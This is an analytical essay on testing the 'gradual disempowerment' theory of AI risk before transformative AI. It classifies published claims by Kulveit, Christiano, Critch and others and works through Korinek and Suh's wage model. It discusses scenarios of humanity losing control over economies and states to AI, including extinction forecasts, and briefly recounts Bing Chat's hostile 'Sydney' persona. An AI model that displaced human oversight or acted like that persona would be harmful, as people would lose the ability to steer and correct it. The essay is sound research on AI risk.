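# Which gradual disempowerment predictions can be tested before transformative AI

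## What gradual disempowerment claims and what an early test requires

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over large social systems as AI replaces people step by step, with no sudden seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with deliberate misuse, or with an AI system that turns on its makers and takes control quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower route, in which no AI system has to seek power and each may do roughly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues presented the argument to machine-learning researchers at ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, and it reached a general audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

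The outcome that proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument fear is distant and extreme. But the argument starts from pressures on firms, governments and households that they believe are already at work, so we can ask how much of it can be checked today.

### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, each building on the ones before it:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments now serve human wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
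2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to run.
3. As AI replaces people inside these systems, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
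5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and possibly unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on step two. Explicit influence is what people do deliberately to steer a system, such as voting, buying, striking, boycotting and donating. Implicit influence comes from being needed, and it works without anyone intending it. A government that depends on taxing its workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and soldiers who come from the population can refuse to fire on it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence does more than explicit influence to keep societies tolerable, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

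The closest real-world analogue is the rentier state, a country whose government relies mainly on oil or similar revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens have less influence over it. The comparison only partly supports the mechanism, because even these governments need human soldiers and officials.

Competition would lead people to allow the replacement in step three, through choices that can each make sense for the person making them. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI systems decide faster. Owners can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human workers but not for software. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason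 to learn or teach it, which makes the takeover more likely. This is called anticipatory disinvestment.

Gradual disempowerment does not require AI that works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an intermediate stage in which people first compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams are cheaper and faster than people alone, but their work reflects values that people alone would not have expressed, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while every team still includes a person. Counting the people who still have jobs would then miss part of the process.

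The damage spreads in step five because those with influence in one system can use it to gain influence in another. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Attempts to fix one system can also shift the problem to another. If AI takes over paid work, a government might tax the profits and send the money to its citizens. This would replace their lost income, but it would make them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

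Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account contains only feedback that makes things worse. It hardly mentions organised resistance or open conflict, although both have redirected earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection, answering that people who turn to the state or to public opinion for protection will find both under pressure from the same economic interests. This shows how resistance could fail, but not that it would. They also say that the economy, culture and the state influence one another regardless of whether the effects serve human values. If so, that influence could correct harms as easily as spread them. For example, a public backlash can change laws, and laws can change what firms find profitable. The chain therefore looks most likely to break at steps three and five.

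### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Step six covers two quite different losses. One is relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence but stay well off. For example, wages might shrink to almost nothing as a share of national income while households live comfortably on investments and state payments. The economy would grow fast, but AI systems would make most of the decisions about spending and investment, and a growing share of output would go to vast computing projects that serve no human purpose.

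Absolute disempowerment means that people lose the ability to meet basic needs. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' examples, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until ordinary households cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is rich by standard measures.

Rising living standards are evidence against absolute disempowerment, at least for now, but only very weak evidence against relative disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect it to arrive alongside visible prosperity that may mask it.

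*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at a given moment from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing a task to an AI system is neither of these, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Nobody can observe permanence in 2026, so early evidence can at most show whether people are losing influence, how fast, and whether they can still regain it.

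### What counts as transformative AI

Here, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Other writers use "transformative" differently. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor call electricity and the internet transformative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and the internet, at least, would be a lower bar than the industrial revolution. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for a jump in what the technology can do when they write that people could lose influence without any "single transformative advance in AI capabilities".

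Under a definition based on effects, a model can outperform specialists at their own work and still not be transformative until firms and governments have reorganised around it. By this standard, the period since 2023 falls before transformative AI. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the writer Derek Thompson read the economic figures as showing average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation.

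### Three rival accounts

Evidence for gradual disempowerment has to be evidence against an alternative. Three other accounts also allow for large changes from AI, but they differ on whether people as a whole lose influence, how fast change happens, and who loses.

The adjustment view is that AI will follow the pattern of earlier automation, in which machines took over weaving, laundry and arithmetic, and people moved to other, often more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history but reply that a calculator still needed someone who knew which sums to do, whereas AI may take over that judgement too and leave displaced workers with little other work to move to. People who hold the adjustment view predict job losses in particular occupations, then new kinds of work, and no lasting fall in how much the economy depends on people. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to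 work on?*, defends a similar view, arguing that future jobs will be radically different but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that new AI capabilities change society slowly. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limits and gives people a chance to steer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so that barrier was partly due to product design. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still hold in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational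 change sets the pace. Narayanan allows for one exception, a future discontinuity such as AI that improves itself.

**Concentration of power among a few people.** *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the original paper, starts from the point that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition may force an owner to use AI, but it does not force anyone to let AI own property. Governments might well neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but it is much harder to see how presidents and chief executives would also lose control if their AI systems are truthful and follow instructions. The notes include a guess that the disempowerment of all humans, with that technical problem solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They also acknowledge that disempowerment of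 everyone is more plausible if AI systems are persistently a little misaligned.

### Three conditions for an early test

An early test is an observation that can be made before transformative AI and whose expected result differs between gradual disempowerment and rival theories. It must meet three conditions.

An early test requires an outcome that can be observed now. No large state yet gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, so nobody can check whether such a state neglects its citizens. Other outcomes may already exist but lack a standard to measure them against. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many systems have no outside reference point for how well they serve people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a clear, formal framework for defining gradual disempowerment, and suggests that as the concept becomes clearer,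 long-running studies might detect the process before its worst effects.

The theory and its rivals must also lead to different predictions. Thompson concluded from average growth and low unemployment that AI so far looks like a normal general-purpose technology. The figures fit that view, but they also fit an early stage of gradual disempowerment, adjustment, and the slow enrichment of a few owners. They count against forecasts of rapid mass job loss, such as the white-collar "bloodbath" that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of, but those forecasts are a separate claim from gradual disempowerment.

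News about AI models has the same weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so how capable a new model is provides little evidence about whether they are right. Concentration of power is harder still to tell apart from gradual disempowerment, because ordinary citizens lose influence in both cases. A test would need to track whether ministers, owners and executives keep control, as concentration of power predicts, or eventually lose it, as gradual disempowerment predicts.

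Finally, the outcome must be attributable to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still follow it, but laws can grow more complex for other reasons. A study therefore needs a comparison, for example between similar organisations that did and did not adopt the same tool. Attribution is harder because, as Jedlička points out, people act on their interpretation of a situation. Depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. Similarly, a firm may stop training beginners because its managers expect AI to do the work, whether or not it can. Kulveit and colleagues count that as part of their mechanism, so researchers have to decide in advance whether to count the effects of expectations about AI as effects of AI.

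A hypothetical study of insurers shows how the conditions work together. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, professional codes and regulation to keep people in charge of serious decisions, as they say happens in medicine. Researchers could follow similar insurers before and after they adopt the same AI system for handling claims. If the insurers that cut human review win customers and the others copy them, even where mistakes are expensive, that favours gradual disempowerment over slow diffusion. If the former reviewers move on to larger decisions that are essential to the firm, that supports the adjustment view. To draw conclusions about concentration of power, the researchers would also need to check whether the executives who removed the reviewers can still understand and overrule the system.

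## Which published claims concern the present and which concern more capable systems

An early test needs an outcome that someone can observe now, so a lot depends on how capable AI must be before a prediction applies. Writers on gradual disempowerment often pass from the present to a distant future within one paragraph, and it is easy to mistake a forecast about the 2040s for a description of 2026. Their claims fall into four classes:

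- Statements about the present describe what is already happening.
- Process claims concern pressures or trends that should already be visible at low levels of AI capability.
- Threshold claims apply only once AI can replace people in most or nearly all roles.
- End states are the final outcomes that people fear, such as being unable to afford food.

Early tests come mainly from claims about process. A claim about the present may be true and still fit every rival account, in which case it can't help decide between them. Claims about thresholds and end states can't be tested until AI meets their conditions.

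### Sorting the original paper

Kulveit and colleagues introduce three examples with the words "even now". AI companies have a reason to oppose some regulation, because it could reduce their future profits. States compete over AI research. Some people, out of self-interest, are trying to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI. These examples are plausible, but they don't distinguish gradual disempowerment from rival accounts, because companies opposed costly rules long before AI, and states competed over earlier technologies without ordinary people losing their place in the economy. The examples do show that the incentives exist, which is all Kulveit and colleagues use them for.

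Kulveit and colleagues' most specific example of something that has already happened is cultural. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes presented itself as "Sydney", a volatile and at times hostile character. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. They also say that it did little harm and that AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it, so the example also shows people noticing and correcting a problem.

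Other statements about the present are useful as baselines. Kulveit and colleagues write that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and that around 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour for more than a century. They also write that people have handed only a few economic choices to automated systems, mainly in product recommendation, trading and logistics. By their account, then, human decisions still guided most of the economy in January 2025.

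Anticipatory disinvestment is the clearest process claim in the paper. It requires only that people expect automation, and Kulveit and colleagues say it speeds the move away from human skills "even before automation is fully realized". If employers and students keep investing as much as ever in skills they expect AI to take over, that is already evidence against this part of the theory.

The claim about competitive pressure to delegate to AI is harder to classify because it covers both present and more capable systems. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement, and that the pressure on firms grows as AI becomes capable across a broad range of mental work. A mild version should apply already, since firms that use AI for a job it does well and cheaply should gain on firms that do not. In the strong version, a company that keeps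 strict human oversight can no longer compete at all. That assumes AI makes better and faster decisions than managers about investment and supply chains, which Kulveit and colleagues expect only "eventually". A study of one task in one industry can test the mild version, but a negative result would not refute the strong version.

The main mechanism in Kulveit and colleagues' paper depends on AI much more capable than today's. They expect humans to lose influence once there are "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including decision making, art and companionship as well as paid labour.

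The claim furthest from the present is that people could become unable to meet their basic needs. Markets might stop producing goods that use many resources and serve only people, because supplying AI systems is more profitable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this could begin with rising prices for such goods, before some necessities become unavailable. Rising prices are a weak early sign, since housing and energy become more expensive for many reasons unrelated to AI.

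### Conditions and dates in other accounts

Other writers describe similar declines under different conditions. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers what happens if nobody solves intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He argues that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing crime. Machine learning would widen this gap because it can try huge numbers of strategies for reaching any measurable goal. As a result, human reasoning would slowly lose its power to steer society.

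Kulveit and colleagues think human influence can erode even when every AI system does what its owner asked. Evidence that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend would therefore weaken Christiano's forecast a good deal, but theirs much less.

Christiano's forecast is also hard to test in its early years, because the visible signs would be lobbying, misleading statistics and partial reforms, all of which existed before machine learning. He predicts that people "really will be getting richer for a while", that the forces taking control away from them will look much like corporate lobbying, and that for some time people will notice bad measures and fix them. He also thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

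In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, interact and weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. The argument does not depend on AI matching human intelligence, so the build-up could in principle begin with present systems. But Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set society's critical threshold and expects temporary recoveries along the way, so a few good years would not refute the hypothesis. It also covers more than gradual disempowerment, since a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would support it without showing that people were losing influence over the economy or the state.

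Several accounts place the problem only after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts it in a "Phase 2", after people have solved alignment, when AI is ahead of humans in essentially all domains and the gap is growing. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, an interview with one of the 2025 paper's co-authors, also places the problem after AGI.

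Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who also runs a health technology company, gives the most precise dates. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2029 at 80%. Critch gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gives a further 50% chance that people die out more slowly, after gradually handing control to AGI by automating enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Critch confirmed to readers that the two routes do not overlap, so the total chance of extinction is 85%.

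Almost nothing in Critch's forecast can be shown to be wrong by 2026. Critch wrote in 2024 that the problems might not become obvious for another five to ten years, so a lack of visible trouble now is consistent with the forecast. The first main prediction that can be checked is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029. Researchers could already use an anonymous survey to test one other claim. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seem to accept causing human extinction in the service of other goals. The survey would help show whether some people would tolerate the process, but not whether it has started.

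*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets its scenario later still, around 2049, but its model relies on estimates from existing research on organisations and skills. The model assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year. The paper's evidence includes a study in which people who relied on AI lost 10% to 15% of their skill per month. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% over a year, while the highest annual rate in the model's sensitivity analysis is 15%. An institution's capacity need not erode at the same rate as a worker's skill, but the gap shows how loosely present evidence constrains the model. Researchers could measure the erosion rate before 2049.

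Mowshowitz thinks gradual disempowerment might take only a few years. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction 10 to 20 years away. Mowshowitz also says the point of no return may already have passed. No early test can address that possibility, because passing that point need not cause any observable change.

The table sorts the main claims. It includes two that David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made in an August 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

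| Class | Claim | Source | Condition attached | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Companies, states and some individuals already have incentives that favour AI over human influence | Kulveit and colleagues | None | "Even now" (January 2025) |
| Present | Easily measured goals are easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones | Christiano | None | "Already" (2019) |
| Present | More than 1% of AI developers, perhaps up to 10%, accept causing human extinction for other goals | Critch | None | 2024 |
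| Present | Disempowerment is happening "in a few small ways" | Duvenaud, in 80,000 Hours | None | August 2025 |
| Process | Firms and individuals invest less in human skills | Kulveit and colleagues | They expect AI to take over the work | Before full automation |
| Process | Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind | Kulveit and colleagues | AI is capable across a broad range of mental work | "Soon" for the pressure to begin |
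| Process | Machine learning favours measurable goals over what people really want | Christiano | Intent alignment remains unsolved | None |
| Process | Many smaller harms weaken society's resilience | Kasirzadeh | The harms interact and build up | None; illustrative scenario set in 2040 |
| Threshold | People lose both deliberate influence and the influence that comes from being needed | Kulveit and colleagues | Machines are more competitive in almost all functions | None |
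| Threshold | People lose control even though AI follows instructions | Mowshowitz | AI is ahead in essentially all domains | None; perhaps within a few years |
| Threshold | People cede control of the economy | Critch | AGI exists and people have survived its arrival | 40% chance between 2030 and 2040 |
| Threshold | States can no longer tolerate today's level of protest | Duvenaud, in Wiblin's highlights | Perhaps 30% to 40% of people have large amounts of free time | None |
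| End state | People cannot meet basic needs | Kulveit and colleagues | AI outcompetes people for resources, or markets stop serving them | None |
| End state | Society collapses beyond recovery | Kasirzadeh | A triggering event strikes a weakened society | None |
| End state | The last humans die | Critch | Automated industries can sustain themselves | 2040 to 2050 |

None of these claims includes a measurable level that AI or society should have reached by 2026, so researchers who want to test the process claims have to supply the numbers themselves. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly complains that the wider literature rarely sets out step by step how AI could get from its current capabilities to a catastrophe.

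### Why a comfortable short run is no evidence against the theory

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that "in the short run, this probably looks really good for the average human". Nearly all goods and services would become cheaper, and services would improve. People might live well for a long time while having little power. The frightening phase comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land, energy or some other basic resource runs short and people must compete with machines for it. Duvenaud thinks people might lose the competition for political power before then.

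Duvenaud's "short run" refers to the comfortable early years of a world in which AI already drives the economy and few people do productive work, not to 2025. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had discussed that world with him at length before asking how its economy would develop. Duvenaud's answer did not cover how displaced workers would fare during the transition to it, but his remark still strengthens the case against using present living standards as a test.

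This rules out average consumption, consumer prices and the quality of services as early tests. Public satisfaction with politicians is also unsuitable, because Duvenaud expects politicians who use AI to be more effective and voters to feel better represented, at least at first. Christiano's argument casts doubt on any measure that an organisation can improve without improving what the measure is meant to track, such as reported life satisfaction or reported sense of security. Proponents cannot count good results on these measures as support either, since people who expect ordinary adjustment to AI also predict them.

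Better candidates for testing are outcomes that show whether firms and governments still depend on people, and whether people can still overrule the systems they use. Duvenaud ties his own worry to that dependence, saying that a government run by machines would not scare him very much as long as humans remained indispensable in some important roles.

### A gradual and a threshold reading of the same paper

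Kulveit and colleagues (2025) conclude that people could lose influence through many smaller shifts, without any single transformative advance in AI. This is in tension with their central mechanism, which requires machines that outcompete people almost everywhere, because AI that could do that would surely be transformative.

The two statements are logically compatible, because one concerns how the capability arrives and the other concerns how much of it there must eventually be. A long series of modest improvements could produce machines that outcompete people at nearly everything. But this leaves open what happens to human influence as these improvements accumulate, which is the question that matters for evidence from 2023 to 2026.

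On the gradual reading, people lose influence roughly in step with their replacement by AI. Each time AI takes over a role, the people who held it lose some bargaining power, and the organisation has a little less reason to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues support this reading by observing that people already use AI widely for stories, songs and pictures because it is cheap and can tailor its output to each person, even though it cannot always match the best human work. AI can therefore reduce people's influence without being better than them at everything. If this reading is right, the organisations that have replaced the most people should already show some loss of human influence, and repeated failures to find any would count against it.

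On the threshold reading, people keep their influence until very late, because an organisation that still needs them for one essential job has to maintain their cooperation. Suppose a government relies on ten groups of people, any one of which can stop it from functioning by refusing to work. If AI replaces seven of the groups, the government still has to avoid antagonising the other three, which may even gain leverage. The large loss of influence comes when AI replaces the last group. If this reading is right, a study in 2026 should find little or no overall loss, and finding none would provide almost no evidence about the eventual outcome.

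The example also shows how both readings can be partly true. The seven replaced groups lose their leverage at once, while the population as a whole keeps most of its leverage. But these early losses look like ordinary adjustment to a new technology, in which some workers lose and others gain. Evidence for the gradual reading therefore has to show that the lost influence did not pass to other people.

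Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether the threshold or the gradual reading is right, and list the location of "key thresholds or tipping points" among the open research questions. I think the answer differs between the systems they discuss. Their account of the state fits the threshold reading best, since even a heavily automated government must satisfy its soldiers as long as they are human. The economic argument also leans toward that reading, and in the paper's simplified model wages rise at first and collapse only near full automation. Culture fits the gradual reading better, because an hour spent talking to an AI companion can displace an hour with a friend today, whatever AI can do in other fields.

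Anyone testing the theory should therefore say in advance which reading they are testing and in which system. Otherwise they can count a positive finding as support for the gradual reading and use the threshold reading to explain away a negative one.

### How far AI meets the capability condition

The capability condition requires machines to be more competitive than people in almost all functions, so excellent results in one field, however hard, do not meet it. Competitiveness depends on price as well as quality. An employer may replace a person with a machine that does worse work if it is much cheaper, so a test that compares only the quality of the work could miss some cases of replacement.

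AI that only matches people at their work may not put them out of work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud accepted that people would in principle remain employable at some wage even beside better machines, because both sides could gain from trade. He expects this to fail in practice once employing people is more trouble than their work is worth. Wiblin agreed with economists that machines might have to far exceed human ability before people could not find jobs at all.

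AI may automate physical work last. In the exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Davidad expects extinction to come much later than loss of control, partly because robotics is difficult. AI could therefore outperform people at nearly all office work while the economy and the army still needed people for physical work.

Employment figures suggest that AI had not met the condition by mid-2026. Unemployment was below 5% in the figures Derek Thompson cited in May, which would be hard to explain if employers were already getting better value from machines in almost every role.

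These employment figures are an imperfect guide to what AI can do, since firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool. But the influence workers have from being needed depends on what organisations can manage without them in practice, and employers that keep people on evidently still need many of them. Workers may lose some leverage once a firm could replace them, even if it hasn't yet, and employment figures would not show that.

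The threshold claims therefore predict very little about 2023 to 2026. The gradual reading does make predictions about this period, and they can be tested in a single profession. Mathematics is a good candidate because strict checks on proofs let AI systems try many approaches and discard those that fail. If mathematicians still decide which problems matter and whom to hire, that would show that AI can take over some of the hardest work in a field without taking away people's influence over it. If those decisions pass to the companies that own the models, mathematicians will have lost influence to other people, as the concentration-of-power account predicts.

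## Why wages and jobs may look healthy before full automation

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the economic side of their argument with a chart in which AI takes over all human tasks within a fixed number of years. Wages grow at first, then collapse while people still do some of the work. The chart follows simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). If the chart is roughly right, good pay and low unemployment in 2026 are weak evidence about what comes later.

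### How the model works

Korinek and Suh break all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. One machine can replace one worker on those tasks, while the harder tasks still need people. The tasks complement each other, so having more of one only partly makes up for having less of another.

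In the model everyone has a job, so automation changes wages but never causes unemployment. Technological progress also creates no new elementary tasks. Korinek and Suh accept that technology creates new jobs, but argue that a job like writing prompts for AI systems recombines tasks people already did, such as reading and judging text. Proponents of the adjustment view would dispute this, since they expect new kinds of work to support wages. In the model, a new job protects wages only if it includes something machines cannot do.

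Let f be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines, L the number of workers and A the general level of productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. It is 0 when output needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and Korinek and Suh generally assume a value between 0 and 1. As long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = A × [ f^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

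and the wage is

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) × [ (1−f) × Y/L ]^(1/σ)

Automation pushes wages both up and down. When machines are plentiful, automating another task raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, so an extra worker adds less output. The first effect is larger early on, so wages rise until the second effect overtakes it, and then they fall.

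The fall ends when f reaches K/(K+L). As f rises, each automated task has fewer machines (K/f) and each remaining task has more workers (L/(1−f)), until the two numbers are equal at this threshold. Beyond it, some workers do the same tasks as machines, so a worker earns only what a machine earns. This can happen while some tasks still need people, and the threshold is the same for any σ above zero.

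### A worked example

As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose there are nine machines per worker, A is 1, and output needs all tasks in fixed proportions. With no automation, each worker produces 1 unit and earns 1. When machines can do half the tasks, workers only have to do the other half, so output per worker doubles and the wage rises to 2. If machines can do a share f of tasks, the wage is 1/(1−f), so it reaches 5 when they can do 80%. There are more machines than needed, so their owners earn nothing from them and all income goes to labour.

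At f = 0.9, the nine machines are just enough for the tasks they can do, and output has reached 10. Past that point there are too few machines, so some workers have to help with tasks that machines can do, where a worker produces exactly as much as one machine. The wage falls from 10 to 1, and the labour share falls from 100% to 10%.

Fixed proportions are the extreme case. The last three columns of the table use σ = 0.5, the value in Korinek and Suh's main simulations, and keep the same nine machines per worker.

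| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, fixed proportions | Labour share, fixed proportions | Wage, σ = 0.5 | Labour share, σ = 0.5 | Earnings of one machine, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 100% | 3.24 | 90% | 0.04 |
| 68% | 3.1 | 100% | 4.33 (peak) | 67% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 5 | 100% | 3.24 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 10, then 1 | 100%, then 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |

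When tasks can partly substitute for one another, wages peak and then fall gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. The wage is 3.24 both when machines can do 50% of tasks and when they can do 80%, so the wage level alone is not enough to tell whether wages have peaked. The labour share is enough, because it is 90% in the first case and 36% in the second. It has already fallen by a third by the time wages peak.

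The labour share gives less warning when σ is lower, because it looks healthy for longer. A lower σ means that it is harder for one task to make up for another. In another case from Korinek and Suh, with ten machines per worker and σ = 0.2, wages fall by about 85% once machines can do roughly 83% of tasks. By their equation, the labour share is 98% when machines can do three quarters of tasks, and still 78% when the steep fall in wages begins.

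### Permanent human tasks and faster investment

Suppose law or custom permanently reserves 5% of tasks for people. In the fixed-proportions example with nine machines per worker, the wage still falls to 1 when f passes 0.9. But if the number of machines per worker later rises above 19, labour becomes scarce again and the wage jumps to 20. Korinek and Suh simulate a similar case, in which AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

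If machines accumulate faster, the wage collapse comes later. With 99 machines per worker, the threshold rises from 90% of tasks automated to 99%, and the wage approaches 100 before falling to 1. In the basic model, only full automation makes the collapse certain, because no number of machines can make labour scarce when no task needs it. Under partial automation, the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the same race and adds that wages may fall "even if full automation is never reached".

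Korinek and Suh model the long-run result of machines taking over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. With the parameter values from their simulations, wages grow indefinitely if that rate is below 18% a year, and end up at the low, machine-equivalent level if it is above. Below 9%, faster automation means faster wage growth. The range between 9% and 18% resembles relative disempowerment, since wages keep growing but output grows faster, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. (In their formal statement the share tends to one in this range, which looks like a slip, since their growth rates imply zero.)

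These percentages aren't forecasts. The same parameters imply that the economy grows by 18% a year after full automation, which is far faster than normal. The simulations begin with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines doing 61% of tasks, values chosen to match a labour share of 66%. From that starting point, more automation would lower wages if the stock of machines stayed fixed, so wages can grow in the early years only because investment keeps up with automation.

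Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under slow, steady automation. Automating research improves the outlook, because faster technical progress can raise wages again after a collapse.

### What other growth models add

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which AI can in principle do all work and computing keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing (energy production may be an example), from supplementary work, which need not expand (live performance may be an example). Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. A person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, and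 since total computing grows without limit, labour's share of income goes to zero.

Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two results use different baselines. In the worked example, the wage falls from 10 to 1, and 1 is what workers earned before any automation. Restrepo's argument fails if production also needs something finite, such as land, because the AI-free zone would have to compete for it. Kulveit and colleagues have this situation in mind when they describe people who cannot afford necessities.

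The path to that end state depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can jump up or down, and people with a given skill take a sudden pay cut when AI becomes able to do the last task that required it. The collapse in Kulveit and colleagues' chart can therefore happen only if AI's abilities grow faster than the supply of machines.

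Restrepo's result also limits what wage data can show about workers' influence. A strike by half the workforce could bring down the economy today, but it would hardly matter in the long run of his model. Workers would by then have lost the influence that comes from being needed, even if their pay had never fallen.

Other economists stress how long a few remaining human tasks could hold the economy back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links, because total output depends most on whatever is scarcest. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive machines for all of that work would raise GDP by only about 18%. As support, they note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

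Jones and Tonetti then project the US economy forward under three assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100%. If people keep 3% of tasks permanently, capital's share falls to zero and labour receives nearly all income. In an intermediate case, capital's share stays near 36%. When they calibrate the model to the history of private business, growth along the three paths is "indistinguishable for the next 75 years", so growth figures from 2023 to 2026 cannot show which path the economy is on.

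Growth figures can provide some evidence about speed. In a second calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth starts at 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030. The roughly average US growth that Derek Thompson described in May 2026 fits that version poorly, but it does not count against the slower version.

Weak links also matter within a single job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs whose tasks depend on one another. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest, so labour income can rise under partial automation. They conclude that the usual measures of AI exposure, which add up risk task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Rising pay in a highly exposed occupation is therefore consistent with their model, and it does not show that AI will never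 take over the remaining tasks.

### Whether the model predicts anything

A critic may say that the theory predicts little if wages can rise or fall. I think that is true for wages alone. Rising wages fit the early part of Korinek and Suh's path, but they also fit the three rival accounts. Falling wages would also have many possible explanations, including an ordinary recession.

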